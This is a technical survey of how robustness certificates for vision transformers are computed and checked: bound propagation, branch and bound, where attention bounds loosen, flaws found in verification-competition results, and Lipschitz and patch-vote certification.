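Shao and colleagues could not certify any text image against rotation in a reasonable time. When an image turns through a range of angles, each pixel takes on a wide range of values, and a box that contains all those values also contains images that look nothing like the original. Earlier work on MNIST dealt with this by dividing the problem into roughly 300 ranges of angles and each of those into another 300 parts, which makes about 90,000 pieces for a single digit. Shao and colleagues estimate that a finer division could take weeks per text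 image.

### Training for certification

How a ViT was trained affects how much of its robustness a verifier can prove. Shao and colleagues trained text-reading networks against PGD attacks of different strengths, from no attack to an epsilon of 0.1, and then verified them at an epsilon of 0.003. For the ViT, the best compromise between certified share and accuracy was an attack strength of about 0.025, roughly eight times the verification epsilon. Stronger attacks did not raise the certified share further, and accuracy fell steeply. The LSTM networks tolerated attacks of about 0.05 before they lost much accuracy.

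If the pattern in the text reader carries over to CIFAR-10, training Shi and colleagues' ViTs against changes somewhat larger than 1/255 would have allowed more images to be certified but reduced accuracy.

Certified training goes a step further and puts the bounds themselves into the training objective. The usual loss for a classifier depends only on the margins $m_i$ against the rival classes:

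$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne c} e^{-m_i}\Big)$$

Certified training replaces each margin $m_i$ in the loss with a lower bound on that margin over the whole allowed set. The resulting loss is at least as large as the loss on any allowed image, so reducing it lowers the limit on the worst-case loss. IBP is a popular way to compute the bounds during training because it takes little computation and a network can learn weights for which even interval bounds are fairly tight.

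Transformers make this difficult because their interval bounds start so loose. Suppose the true smallest margin against each of nine rival classes is 1, which gives a loss of about 1.5. If IBP gives a lower bound of −20 for each margin, the loss rises to 22.2. At full weight, this term would far outweigh the ordinary loss, and the network might reduce it mainly by shrinking its weights until it could barely tell the classes apart.

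According to Ladner and colleagues, the designers of one of the two competition ViTs relied mainly on adversarial training and added an IBP loss with a weight of only 0.01. In the example above, the added term would contribute about 0.2 to the loss. This ViT has three layers, three heads and patches of 8 by 8 pixels, and it classifies 62.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The other ViT, trained without the IBP term, reaches 59.8%.

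So a network of this size can reach ordinary accuracy when trained with a small IBP term. The comparison cannot show whether the term helped with certification or affected accuracy, because the second network differs in other ways. It has two layers and patches of 16 by 16, and it was trained at an epsilon of 2/255 instead of 1/255. A fair test would compare the certified accuracy of the same architecture trained with and without the IBP term.

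Other researchers train ViTs for a different kind of certificate, based on a limit on how fast the class scores can change as the image changes. *CertViT* (2023) applies this to six-layer ViTs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) applies it to a ViT variant that shifts features between neighbouring positions instead of using attention. Both certify against ℓ2-bounded changes, so their certified accuracies are not directly comparable with the ℓ∞ figures above.

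## Which part of the network makes the bounds loose?

The part that loosens the bounds most varies between networks. In ViTs with an MLP, almost all of the improvement from branch and bound comes from splitting ReLU units. In simpler networks with a linear classifier, treating softmax exactly helps verifiers a great deal. The sources of error are also hard to separate, because loose bounds in attention widen the input ranges of later layers.

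Softmax attention is the usual explanation for loose bounds. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi name it at the start of their paper as the reason transformers are harder to verify than feedforward networks. Ataei attributes the difficulty to the step before softmax, where queries and keys are multiplied. Vertex-Softmax shows that softmax is easy to handle when the score intervals are fixed, but the problem is NP-hard when the query and tokens vary within boxes. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee an answer within 0.5% of the output's range once a score can vary by one or two units. This theorem concerns the hardest possible cases, so it doesn't establish which step loosens the bounds most in a trained image classifier.

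### Splitting only the ReLU units

To test this, Shi and colleagues (2024) ran branch and bound on their four CIFAR-10 ViTs with splits allowed only at ReLU units. They compared the results with those of the full GenBaB, which can also split the inputs of products, divisions, exponentials and the other nonlinear operations.

| Cases verified | 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 layer, 6 heads | 2 layers, 3 heads | 2 layers, 6 heads |
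|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting only ReLU units | 47 | 70 | 63 | 55 |
| Splitting every nonlinearity | 49 | 72 | 65 | 56 |

Without branching, the same verifier proved 22 cases in total. ReLU splits raised that to 235, and the other splits added only seven more. Two rules for choosing the next ReLU unit gave the same counts on each of the four networks.

Splitting works well on ReLU units because one split at zero removes a unit's whole error, whereas splitting the range of a factor in a product only shrinks the error. If the two factors have ranges of width $w_x$ and $w_y$, a plane below the product can be too low by up to $w_x w_y$. Halving one range halves that error, so reducing it to a sixteenth takes four rounds of halving and produces 16 cases. The example network with 16 patches also has 16 times as many products as ReLU units.

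So the experiment shows where a split quickly tightens the bounds. It doesn't show that the bounds on attention are tight, and there are several reasons to doubt that they are.

GenBaB saves time by keeping most of its stored ranges fixed while it branches. When it splits a query coordinate, it tightens the planes that bound the products using that coordinate, but it doesn't recompute the ranges of the resulting scores. The relaxations of the exponentials therefore stay as loose as before. GenBaB can split a score directly, but only one at a time. A verifier that updated all the ranges might gain more from splits in attention, though each case would take longer.

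ReLU splits can also remove looseness that began in the attention bounds. Suppose the true input range of a ReLU unit is 1 to 2, so the unit is linear for every allowed image. If loose attention bounds widen the computed range to −1 to 3, the verifier has to relax the unit, and the relaxation's upper line is 0.25 to 0.5 too high over the true range. Splitting at zero removes this error. The proof then appears to depend on the split in the MLP, although tighter attention bounds would have made that split unnecessary.

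The MNIST networks of Wei and colleagues give more direct evidence that attention bounds are loose. These networks have no ReLU units after attention to split, and GenBaB left about half of the possible cases undecided on the largest one. Branching did help on the medium network, so splitting in or before attention can be useful when there is nothing better to split.

Shrinking the domains that branch and bound has to search also helps. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) does this with linear constraints. On a ViT, it verified more properties than its baseline in about half the time, with nearly 45% fewer subproblems. These totals don't separate the effect of attention from that of the MLP.

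### What remains when softmax is exact

A more direct way to locate the looseness is to make one step exact and measure the remaining gap. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi did this on tiny attention problems with two input dimensions and an epsilon of 0.2. With so few dimensions, they could search a dense grid for the true minimum, which is impossible with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The table gives the average gaps between that minimum and the certified bound when softmax is solved exactly.

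| Source of the gap | One attention row | Two rows with a residual sum | ReLU layer after attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent score intervals | 0.048 | 0.228 | – |
| Separate bounds on the values | 0.157 | – | – |
| Separate worst case for each row | – | 0.151 | – |
| Relaxation of later layers | – | – | 0.625 |
| Total | 0.205 | 0.379 | 0.625 |

In the one-row test, the value bounds cause about three quarters of the remaining gap. In the test with a ReLU layer, the relaxation of that layer causes all of it. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that the value bounds and the ReLU relaxation are the two main sources of looseness once softmax is exact. Their two-row test doesn't quite fit this conclusion, because 60% of its gap comes from the score intervals.

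The exact solution improved on the log-sum-exp bounds of Wei and colleagues by 0.048 with one row and 0.168 with two. In both cases the remaining gap was larger than the improvement, so the softmax relaxation accounted for less than half of the total looseness on these problems.

The three columns come from different problems, so 0.625 and 0.157 don't show that later layers are four times as harmful as value bounds. The shares could also be very different in a trained network with 16 patches. A similar breakdown for a trained ViT would be more informative, but without a grid search the true minimum could only be estimated from attacks.

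### Four ways to lose information

Each row of the table corresponds to something the verifier forgets about the image.

All the attention scores in a row use the same query, so changing that query affects them all. Suppose a query coordinate ranges from 1 to 2 and two fixed keys multiply it by 1 and 0.8. The difference between the scores is always between 0.2 and 0.4, which puts the first attention weight between 0.55 and 0.60. If the verifier stores only each score's range, 1 to 2 and 0.8 to 1.6, it must allow for a difference from −0.6 to 1.2 and a weight from 0.35 to 0.77. Even an exact softmax solver can't recover the relationship between the scores from these separate ranges.

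*A token's score and value depend on the same pixels.* Suppose a pixel changes by $\delta$, which lies between −1 and 1, and two tokens share the attention. Before attention weighting, the first token has a score of $0.5\delta$ and contributes $\delta$ to the margin, while the second has a score and contribution of 0. The first token's contribution is lowest, at −1, when its score is also lowest and it gets only 38% of the attention, so the true minimum is −0.38. A verifier that bounds scores and values separately combines the contribution of −1 with the highest attention weight, 62%, which occurs only at $\delta = 1$, and returns −0.62.

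Ataei proves that this loss is unavoidable for any method that sees only the two ranges. If the score and the contribution depended on two different pixels, their ranges would not change, and −0.62 would be the true minimum. Such a method, if sound, must return a bound valid in both cases, so it can't do better than −0.62 in either.

Minimising each row separately loosens the bound when rows have different worst cases. Suppose brightening a pixel lowers one row's contribution by 0.2 and raises another's by 0.2, and darkening it does the reverse. The sum never changes, but adding the two separate minimums lowers the bound by 0.4. The example network has 64 rows for each rival class, compared with two in the tiny test, so many more of these conflicts are possible.

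The same problem affects any method that relaxes one operation at a time. Ataei's example is the variance inside layer normalisation. If a token of length $d$ starts with equal coordinates and can move by a total distance of $\rho$, its variance can reach at most $\rho^2/d$. Bounding each squared coordinate separately gives $(d-1)\rho^2/d$, because it lets every coordinate use the whole distance. For a token of 32 numbers, that is 31 times too large. Pixel-wise limits let more coordinates move at once, so the factor for an image would probably be smaller.

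*Later layers need their own relaxations.* The verifier must replace the MLP's ReLU units with straight lines before it can work out how attention affects the margin. In Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's hybrid, the exact softmax step comes after these lines are fixed, so it can't correct them.

Measurements on language models also suggest that the products and the MLP loosen the bounds most. Ataei perturbed one token slightly at the input of a GPT-2 block and examined the nonlinear part of the block's response. The sum of the separate worst cases of all the operations was a median of 140 times the true maximum. The MLP's activation function and the products of attention weights with values contributed 79% to 92% of that sum. But GPT-2 is much wider than these ViTs, and its MLP doesn't use ReLU.

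Liu and colleagues changed only the planes that bound products in attention, which isolates their effect. For one-layer text classifiers, the largest epsilon they could certify barely increased. With six layers, it grew by a factor of 3.6 in the best case. This suggests that loose bounds on products do more damage in deeper networks, where each layer passes its errors to the next.

### Why exact softmax still helps so much

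Solving softmax exactly raised the certified rate from 20% to 78% on MNIST zeros and ones, which seems odd if softmax causes only a minority of the looseness. But those networks have a linear classifier directly after attention, so later layers add no looseness, and with two classes each proof needs only one positive margin.

For all ten digits at an epsilon of 0.02, exact softmax added about 10 percentage points on correctly classified images in networks without an MLP and about 4 in networks with one. The MLP therefore explains only part of the difference from the two-digit result, and the number of classes explains much of the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the networks with and without an MLP also differ in accuracy.

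The average bounds suggest that the softmax error was similar in networks with and without an MLP. At 0.02, exact softmax raised the average bound by 6.0 on the ten-digit networks without an MLP and by 6.4 on the larger Fashion-MNIST networks with one, but both averages stayed negative. Margins on different datasets don't have a common scale, so the similarity may be partly luck, but softmax was clearly a source of looseness in both. Removing the softmax error produces certificates only when the other sources of looseness are small enough.

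The looseness of the bounds also depends on the perturbation size, epsilon. Ataei shows that treating scores and values separately can cause an error proportional to epsilon. On GPT-2's attention heads, CROWN's error grew roughly with epsilon squared, or slightly faster. CROWN should therefore have a smaller error than the separate treatment when epsilon is small and a larger one when it is large.

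On GPT-2, CROWN's median error at the smallest perturbation tested was 8% of the output's true range, compared with 21% for a simple method that treats scores and values separately. At ten times that perturbation size, CROWN's error was 217% and the simple method's was 27%. Vertex-CROWN also treats scores and values separately, which may explain why the hybrid improved few bounds on Fashion-MNIST at an epsilon of 0.01 and nearly all of them at 0.02. So the claim that softmax attention is the obstacle fits CROWN best at larger epsilons, where its bounds on attention become very loose.

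### Where the time goes

The running time of the hybrid is also concentrated outside softmax. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measured it on their MNIST networks with an MLP:

| Step | Seconds per image | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct CROWN bound | 0.106 | 9.4% |
| Bounds on scores, values and later layers | 1.015 | 89.9% |
| Exact softmax | 0.0002 | 0.02% |
| Other overhead | 0.008 | 0.7% |
| Total | 1.129 | 100% |

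For each image, the verifier needs ranges for 1,024 scores and 1,024 ReLU inputs, and 9,216 coefficients for the attention weights. The researchers estimated the softmax time from a separate benchmark and attributed the remaining time to the surrounding bounds, without dividing it among scores, values and later layers. A faster softmax solver would therefore save almost no time.

Tighter surrounding bounds would probably take longer to compute. Ataei's most accurate method keeps scores and values linked, but when the query varied, it took a median of 22 seconds for a GPT-2 head attending to five tokens and 382 seconds for one attending to thirteen. The example network would need 576 such bounds per image. Its heads are much smaller than GPT-2's, but even at 0.2 seconds per bound, the time Ataei's method took on tiny synthetic heads with two to four tokens, each image would take almost two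 minutes.

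## What have the verification competitions shown, and can the answers be trusted?

The 2023 verification competition was the first to include a benchmark of ViT classifiers. One tool proved 79 of 200 hard CIFAR-10 cases, and another reported proofs for all 200. The second result was unreliable because the tool depended on an optimiser that could wrongly rule out counterexamples. The competition's scoring did not detect the problem and would probably miss a similar one today, because it can penalise a false proof only when someone produces a counterexample.

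### The ViT benchmark

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. Teams submit verifiers, and the organisers run them on rented cloud computers of equal cost. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) introduces the ViT benchmark, which the alpha,beta-CROWN team proposed.

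Its networks are the two competition ViTs described earlier, a two-layer one and a three-layer one trained with a small IBP term. They have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. If we count only patch tokens, the two-layer network computes 96 attention scores per image and the three-layer network 2,304.

Every case requires a proof at an epsilon of 1/255. To choose the cases, the team took the CIFAR-10 test images and removed those on which an attack succeeded and those that a CROWN-like method could already prove robust. It then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each network. The attack was PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

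Verifiers get 100 seconds per case. At that rate 200 cases can take 5.6 hours, and the competition allows six hours for a whole benchmark, so the limit per case couldn't be much longer. The benchmark's description doesn't give the number of images removed, so the share of cases proved can't be converted into a certified accuracy.

### The 2023 results

Only two of the seven tools entered the ViT benchmark. The result tables list a proof of robustness as "UNSAT" (unsatisfiable) because each case describes a counterexample, and the verifier proves that no permitted image fits that description.

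| | alpha,beta-CROWN | Marabou |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reported as proved | 79 of 200 (39.5%) | 200 of 200 |
| Counterexamples found | 0 | 0 |
| Time per proof | 7 to 41 seconds for most | 12 to 14 seconds for the first 100 cases, 54 to 62 for the rest |
| Hardware | GPU with 24 GB of memory | 64 virtual processors, no GPU |
| Penalties | 0 | 0 |
| Benchmark score | 39.5 | 100 |

Most of alpha,beta-CROWN's proofs finished well inside the 100-second limit, so a slightly longer limit might not have added many. It proved 39.5% of the cases, about half the share that its branch-and-bound algorithm, GenBaB, later proved on four other CIFAR-10 ViTs at the same epsilon (242 of 300). The gap is a poor measure of progress because the later study allowed 300 seconds per case and used different networks with at most two layers. The algorithm also changed. The team first extended branching beyond ReLU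 units for the 2023 competition, and *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists smarter branching decisions among the following year's improvements.

Marabou first computed bounds with a method similar to CROWN. It then wrote the search for a counterexample as a set of constraints and passed them to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. If Gurobi returns "infeasible", no permitted image should change the classification. After the competition, the alpha,beta-CROWN team discovered that Gurobi could return this result even when counterexamples should exist. Brix and colleagues kept Marabou's 200 proofs in the 2023 table but warned that they might later revise the results.

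The 200 answers probably all depended on the faulty second stage, since the benchmark contains only images that a CROWN-like method failed to prove robust. Marabou's times also varied very little within each half of the benchmark, whereas a real search usually takes longer on some images. Many of the images may well be robust, since all of them had survived a strong attack, but Marabou's output is no evidence that they are.

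The error affected the overall ranking. Each benchmark is worth up to 100 points, and Marabou finished second with 594.1, ahead of PyRAT with 585.5 and NeuralSAT with 547.0. Without the 100 points from the ViT benchmark, Marabou would have had 494.1 and finished fourth.

The developers might have caught the fault with a simple test that removed the condition that the classification must change. The original image satisfies all the remaining constraints, so an answer of "infeasible" would have been obviously wrong.

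### Later competitions

In 2024, Brix and colleagues repeated the warning about Gurobi, and Marabou's developers did not list the ViT benchmark among their entries. Alpha,beta-CROWN and PyRAT entered it in 2025, and the number of entrants had grown by 2026. The table shows the tools whose teams listed either this benchmark or all benchmarks in 2025 and 2026.

| Tool | Years | How it arrives at a "verified" answer |
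|---|---|---|
| alpha,beta-CROWN | 2025, 2026 | Linear bounds with branch and bound |
| PyRAT | 2025, 2026 | Zonotopes, with branching on some networks |
| Vibecheck | 2026 | Linear bounds, zonotopes, an optimiser, and branch and bound |
| ACT | 2026 | Bound computation with branch and bound |
| n2v | 2026 | Zonotopes and other sets that enclose the possible outputs, or a probabilistic method |
| SuperSimple | 2026 | CROWN, then alpha-CROWN, without branching |

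Two more tools, NeuralSAT and NNV, entered every benchmark in the 2026 regular track. It is unclear whether that included the ViT benchmark, because Ladner and colleagues list it under the regular track in one table and the extended track in another.

Totals from different years are easier to compare than individual cases. The 2026 files are still named "vit_2023", and the description links to the 2023 version, which suggests that the organisers reuse the same 200 cases. But the original selection was random, and a case number is only a position in a list. Checking whether a tool has newly solved case 37, for example, requires first confirming that both years used the same image and network.

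SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, is a useful baseline. The filter has already removed the images that CROWN can prove, so SuperSimple's proofs should come almost entirely from alpha-CROWN. On the four ViTs of the GenBaB study, alpha-CROWN without branching proved only 22 of 300 cases. A tool that proved most of the competition's 200 cases in about a second each, with little branching, would therefore need much tighter bounds than alpha-CROWN's, and its answers would need close checking. Speed alone is a weak warning sign, though, because Marabou's unreliable answers took longer than many of alpha,beta-CROWN's proofs.

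Vibecheck, which finished second overall in 2026, was built over two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. People usually trust a verifier partly because its developers know the code in detail. That knowledge may be weaker when an AI system wrote most of the code, so independent tests of Vibecheck's answers matter more. The Marabou case shows that conventionally developed tools need such tests too.

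The main addition to alpha,beta-CROWN in 2025 was Clip-and-Verify, the method that verified more properties of a ViT than its baseline in about half the time. It removes parts of the allowed set where the verifier has already ruled out a counterexample. Suppose a single pixel change $\delta$ ranges from −1 to 1, and the verifier has computed that the margin is at least $0.2 + 0.5\delta$. This bound is positive whenever $\delta$ is above −0.4, so a counterexample could only lie between −1 and −0.4. The verifier can discard the other 70% of the range and compute new bounds on what remains.

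Clip-and-Verify also tightens the stored ranges of neurons inside the network. This may be particularly helpful for ViTs, because GenBaB keeps most of those ranges fixed while it branches. Kaulen and colleagues report that Clip-and-Verify reduced problem size and running time by over 50% on the different task of proving that neural network controllers are stable.

### What the penalties can catch

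In the competition, a tool that reports a counterexample must submit it, and the organisers check it by running the network on it. A tool that reports a proof submits only its answer. The claimed proof earns 10 points if no one finds a counterexample. If another tool submits a valid one, the organisers accept it and penalise the tool that claimed the proof.

This system does catch errors. In 2023, the organisers recorded 71 incorrect results or missing counterexamples, with 35 each for NeuralSAT and NNV and one for alpha,beta-CROWN. None was on the ViT benchmark. Alpha,beta-CROWN solved 721 cases and received one penalty, which is some evidence that its 79 ViT proofs are sound. But most of the 721 cases involved simpler networks, where a bug in the code for attention would not show up.

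The attack upper bound doesn't help with this benchmark either. The filter removed every image on which the attack succeeded, so the upper bound is all 200 cases. A tool that answered "verified" every time without computing anything would not exceed it.

Such a tool could also score well. Let $p$ be the share of cases for which a rival submits a valid counterexample. Always answering "verified" then earns an average of

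$$10(1 - p) - 150p = 10 - 160p$$

points per case, which is positive as long as $p$ is below 1/16. On the ViT benchmark, rivals would need counterexamples for at least 13 of the 200 images to make the strategy lose points, and in 2023 they found none.

Always answering "verified" would fail on a benchmark with enough known counterexamples. For the competition's CIFAR-100 networks, the alpha,beta-CROWN team deliberately kept cases with counterexamples, which make up about 18% of the total. If rivals found all of them, a tool using this strategy would lose an average of 18.8 points per case. The team warns that its ViT benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers because it has no such cases. Adding 40 images with known counterexamples for each network would be an easy improvement, though they would replace some cases that now distinguish the stronger tools.

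A "verified" answer from some tools is not always meant as a proof. SobolBox, which did not enter the ViT benchmark, gives "verified" answers that its developers call "high-confidence but unsound". NNV and n2v include a method called conformal inference, which uses sampled inputs to estimate a range that contains the output with a stated probability. Their descriptions don't specify which benchmarks they use it for.

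A probabilistic guarantee offers much weaker protection against an attacker than a certificate does. Suppose one in a million of the permitted images changes the classification. A test on 10,000 random images would miss all of them about 99% of the time, but an attacker who follows the gradient might find one in seconds. The scoring rules award 10 points for a correct "verified" answer whether it rests on a certificate or a probabilistic guarantee.

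Agreement between tools would be more convincing, provided they don't share code. SuperSimple uses auto_LiRPA, the bound-propagation library that alpha,beta-CROWN's developers wrote for their own verifier. If that library handled softmax incorrectly, both tools could make the same error. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also use auto_LiRPA for the score intervals in their certificates. PyRAT uses zonotopes and separate code, so its agreement with alpha,beta-CROWN on a ViT case would be stronger evidence.

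### Tests with known answers

A more reliable test of soundness uses problems whose answers the testers know in advance. The competition has two benchmarks of this kind, but neither includes attention.

The first, SAT ReLU, turns logic puzzles into neural networks. Each puzzle asks whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a formula, and 50 of the 100 formulas have a solution. Each network input represents one variable and can take any value from 0 to 1. One output reaches 1 if the inputs satisfy the formula, and a second becomes positive if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that concludes that one of the 50 solvable formulas has no satisfying input is wrong, whether or not another tool finds the solution.

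The second, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from ordinary attacks such as PGD. A verifier that "proves" one of these cases has made an error. Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 version, whose networks use fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLU units. The work by Zhou and colleagues that inspired this version also covers ViTs, and the ViT benchmark's proposers refer readers to that work for tests of soundness.

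Marabou's failure shows why a test network's architecture matters. The networks that exposed the fault contained softmax and products of varying quantities. A ReLU benchmark has neither, so Marabou could have passed it with the same fault. The attention networks that Troxell and colleagues built to be provably robust contain softmax but have no counterexamples. They can reveal a verifier that is too weak or reports false counterexamples, but a tool that always answered "verified" would get all 17 right. A good test for ViT verifiers would combine attention with hidden counterexamples.

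ACT, one of the 2026 entrants, uses another check that works on any architecture. It runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the results with its computed bounds. If a neuron takes a value of 2.3 when its computed upper bound is 2.1, the bounds are wrong. This quickly finds large errors in the code for softmax or products, but it can miss small ones because a random image rarely pushes a neuron close to its limit.

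### Rounding errors

Even a verifier without bugs usually relies on rounded numbers. A 32-bit number, for example, has only about seven significant digits.

The earlier Vertex-Softmax example, with coefficients 1, 0 and −1 and scores between −0.5 and 0.5, shows how rounding can produce a false proof. The exact minimum is

$$\frac{e^{-0.5} - e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5} + 2e^{-0.5}} = -0.36418$$

Suppose a computer rounds each exponential to three decimal places, which gives 0.607 and 1.649. The formula then returns −0.36395, slightly above the true minimum, so it is no longer a valid lower bound. If the rest of the margin contributed 0.3641, the verifier would report a positive bound of 0.00015, although the true minimum of the margin would be −0.00008.

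Interval arithmetic with outward rounding prevents this. The computer stores each exponential as a range certain to contain it, here 0.606 to 0.607 and 1.648 to 1.649, and uses the least favourable ends at every step. The lower bound becomes (0.606 − 1.649) / 2.860 = −0.36469, which is slightly looser than the exact minimum but valid.

In Vertex-Softmax, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi describe the same procedure for all $K + 1$ candidates and provide a slow, high-precision version of it. They tested it on 360 random sets of score intervals with up to eight tokens, plus one set with a very wide range of scores, and found no violations. They also compared their fast solver with a search through every corner of the box. With 16 tokens, the two results differed by at most 0.0000005.

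Each margin of an image classifier requires many such solutions. The example network has 64 rows of attention weights for each rival class, so errors of 0.0000005 in every row would add up to about 0.00003. That is less than 0.0001, which every certified margin exceeded in the Fashion-MNIST check described earlier. But the error grows with the size of the coefficients, which may be larger in a trained network than in the solver test.

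These checks cover only the softmax step. The score intervals, value bounds and MLP relaxations come from ordinary floating-point code, where rounding errors can also build up. Adding 784 numbers one after another, one for each pixel of a Fashion-MNIST image, can cause an error of up to about 0.00005 times the sum of their absolute values. If that sum is 10, the worst-case error is about 0.0005, five times the level used in the check. Errors that large are unlikely, because rounding up and rounding down mostly cancel out.

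A verifier can be fully protected against floating-point rounding errors, at least on some hardware. PyRAT's developers state that it accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU. In 2026 they entered it on a machine with a GPU, so whether a particular answer has that protection depends on which processor computed it.

The network itself also rounds numbers. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic describes an ideal network, while the deployed network's scores may vary slightly with the hardware or the order in which the software adds numbers. This matters only for images with a margin very close to zero, but the organisers needed a rule for them.

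Before 2026, the competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the conditions by a small tolerance. A tool could then submit an image slightly outside the allowed set, even if another tool had correctly proved that the set contained no counterexample. Ladner and colleagues now require the image to lie exactly within the set, and they run the network with a fixed version of the software. If the network's scores miss the condition for a counterexample by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't penalise a rival that claimed a proof. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers for the same image without either losing points.

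## What do certificates obtained without bound propagation achieve?

Researchers have also certified ViTs by limiting how fast the class scores can change, by hiding parts of the image and comparing the predictions, and by adding random noise and averaging the results. On CIFAR-10, these methods have certified between a third and more than nine tenths of the test images, often on networks far larger than bound propagation can handle. But they cover image changes other than those in the pixel box, and most of them alter the model or how it makes predictions.

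### A limit on how fast the scores change

Let $f(x)$ be the list of ten class scores. A number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the network if, for any two images,

$$\|f(x') - f(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|x' - x\|_2$$

The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose an attack moves the correct class's score by $a$ and a rival's by $b$. The margin between them falls by $b - a$, which is at most $\sqrt{2}\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$ and therefore at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|x' - x\|_2$. The prediction cannot change within the radius

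$$r = \frac{\min_{i \ne c}\,(f_c(x) - f_i(x))}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With a margin of 2 and an $L$ of 9.1, the certified radius is 0.155, which exceeds the ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.141, usually tested on CIFAR-10. Once $L$ is known, each certificate takes a single run of the network.

A small $L$ is hard to find. The standard method multiplies the constants of the individual layers, but ordinary attention has no such constant. Suppose three tokens have the values $-t$, 0 and $t$, each serving as its own query, key and value. If the middle token moves by a tiny amount, its attention output moves $(2t^2 + 1)/3$ times as far. That factor is 67 when $t$ is 10 and 6,667 when $t$ is 100, and it grows without limit as $t$ increases, so no constant holds for all inputs.

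*CertViT* therefore computes the attention score from the distance between the query and the key instead of their product, and a larger distance gives a lower score. In the example with $t = 10$, the middle token now gives the other two almost no weight, and its output moves about as far as the token itself. The proof that this kind of attention has a Lipschitz constant requires queries and keys to share one weight matrix. Each token's query then equals its own key, so, unlike in ordinary attention, no token can give another more weight than it gives itself.

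Even with this change, a normally trained six-layer ViT for CIFAR-10 had a constant of about $8 \cdot 10^{16}$. The method lowers it by alternately moving every weight towards zero by a fixed amount and adjusting the weights so that each layer still produces nearly its original outputs. After final training, the constant was 9.1. Clean accuracy fell from 81.4% to 75.1%, and certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from zero to 33.1%. PGD left 42.7% of the images correctly classified, so the true robust accuracy lies between 33.1% and 42.7%. The same procedure reached 69.1% on a convolutional network with 2.5 million parameters, fewer than the ViT's 4.1 million.

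The method has not scaled well. Of 14 transformers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, only the two smallest had any certified images (21.7% and 17.3%). The calculation also contains a small error, because it uses 1.12 as the maximum slope of the GeLU function instead of about 1.129. Over six layers, this could make the constant up to 5% too small and the certified radii correspondingly too large.

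LipShiFT, the network of Menon and colleagues, has no attention. Each of its 28 blocks instead shifts values between neighbouring positions. The shift only moves numbers around, so it has no weights to train and cannot increase the distance between two inputs, which gives it a Lipschitz constant of 1. But it mixes only neighbours, much as a convolution does, and a convolutional block replaces the usual MLP, so we can learn little about certifying attention from the network's results.

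Menon and colleagues also replaced GeLU with a function whose Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. GeLU's constant is 1.12, and one such factor in each of 28 blocks could multiply the bound by 24. Their training loss includes the network's Lipschitz constant, so the network learns margins that are large relative to it. With 49 million parameters, LipShiFT has a clean accuracy of 71.8% and a certified accuracy of 63.2% at 36/255. Adding five million computer-generated training images raises these to 73.6% and 65.2%. The best network in their comparison, which is convolutional and has the same number of parameters, reaches 78.1%.

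One step in the calculation may inflate LipShiFT's figures. The network is trained with dropout, which switches off random units, and at test time Menon and colleagues multiply the Lipschitz constant by one minus the dropout rate. But they used PyTorch, where dropout layers do nothing at test time, so the network does not become any less sensitive. With a dropout rate of 0.2, this would overstate every radius by 25%. In their tests, the highest dropout rate gave the best certified accuracy and the worst clean accuracy, and they attribute the gain in certified accuracy to this multiplication. Under a strong set of attacks, the network still classified 65.0% of the images correctly, which is consistent with the 63.2% but does not confirm it.

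### Votes from narrow strips

Defences against arbitrary patches rely on the fact that a pixel hidden from the network cannot affect its prediction. In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) show the network one vertical strip of the image at a time and hide the rest. The network predicts a class for each strip, and the most common class becomes the final prediction.

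If strips are 4 pixels wide, can start at any column and wrap round the edge, a CIFAR-10 image has 32 of them. A patch 5 pixels wide that covers columns 10 to 14 touches every strip that starts between columns 7 and 14, which is eight strips. In general, a patch of width $m$ touches at most $m + b - 1$ strips of width $b$. In the worst case, each of those votes moves from the leading class to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. The prediction is safe if

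$$n_c > \max_{i \ne c} n_i + 2(m + b - 1)$$

where $n_i$ is the number of votes for class $i$ and $c$ is the leading class. For the 5-pixel patch, the lead must exceed 16. If the vote is 25 to 7, the attacker can reduce it to 17 to 15 and the prediction stands. A vote of 24 to 8 could become a tie, so the image gets no certificate.

The formula does not depend on the patch's height, because each strip runs from the top of the image to the bottom. The same certificate therefore covers a 5-pixel-wide band over the full height of the image, which is nearly 16% of its area. The proof relies only on counting votes, so the network can be of any size or design.

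Salman and colleagues used this freedom to compare ViTs with similarly sized ResNets, a standard family of deep convolutional networks. All the networks below voted on strips 4 pixels wide. The last two columns give certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Network that votes | Clean accuracy | 2 by 2 patch | 4 by 4 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.4% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| ViT-S | 88.4% | 75.0% | 63.8% |
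| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 88.2% | 73.9% | 62.0% |
| ViT-B | 90.8% | 78.1% | 67.6% |

Salman and colleagues summarise the gains in certified accuracy as up to 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on ImageNet, though their tables show up to 5.6 and 14. The ViTs classify single strips more accurately, and the vote widens their lead. They suggest that attention helps because it can connect the visible parts of the image in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network has to work through the hidden pixels.

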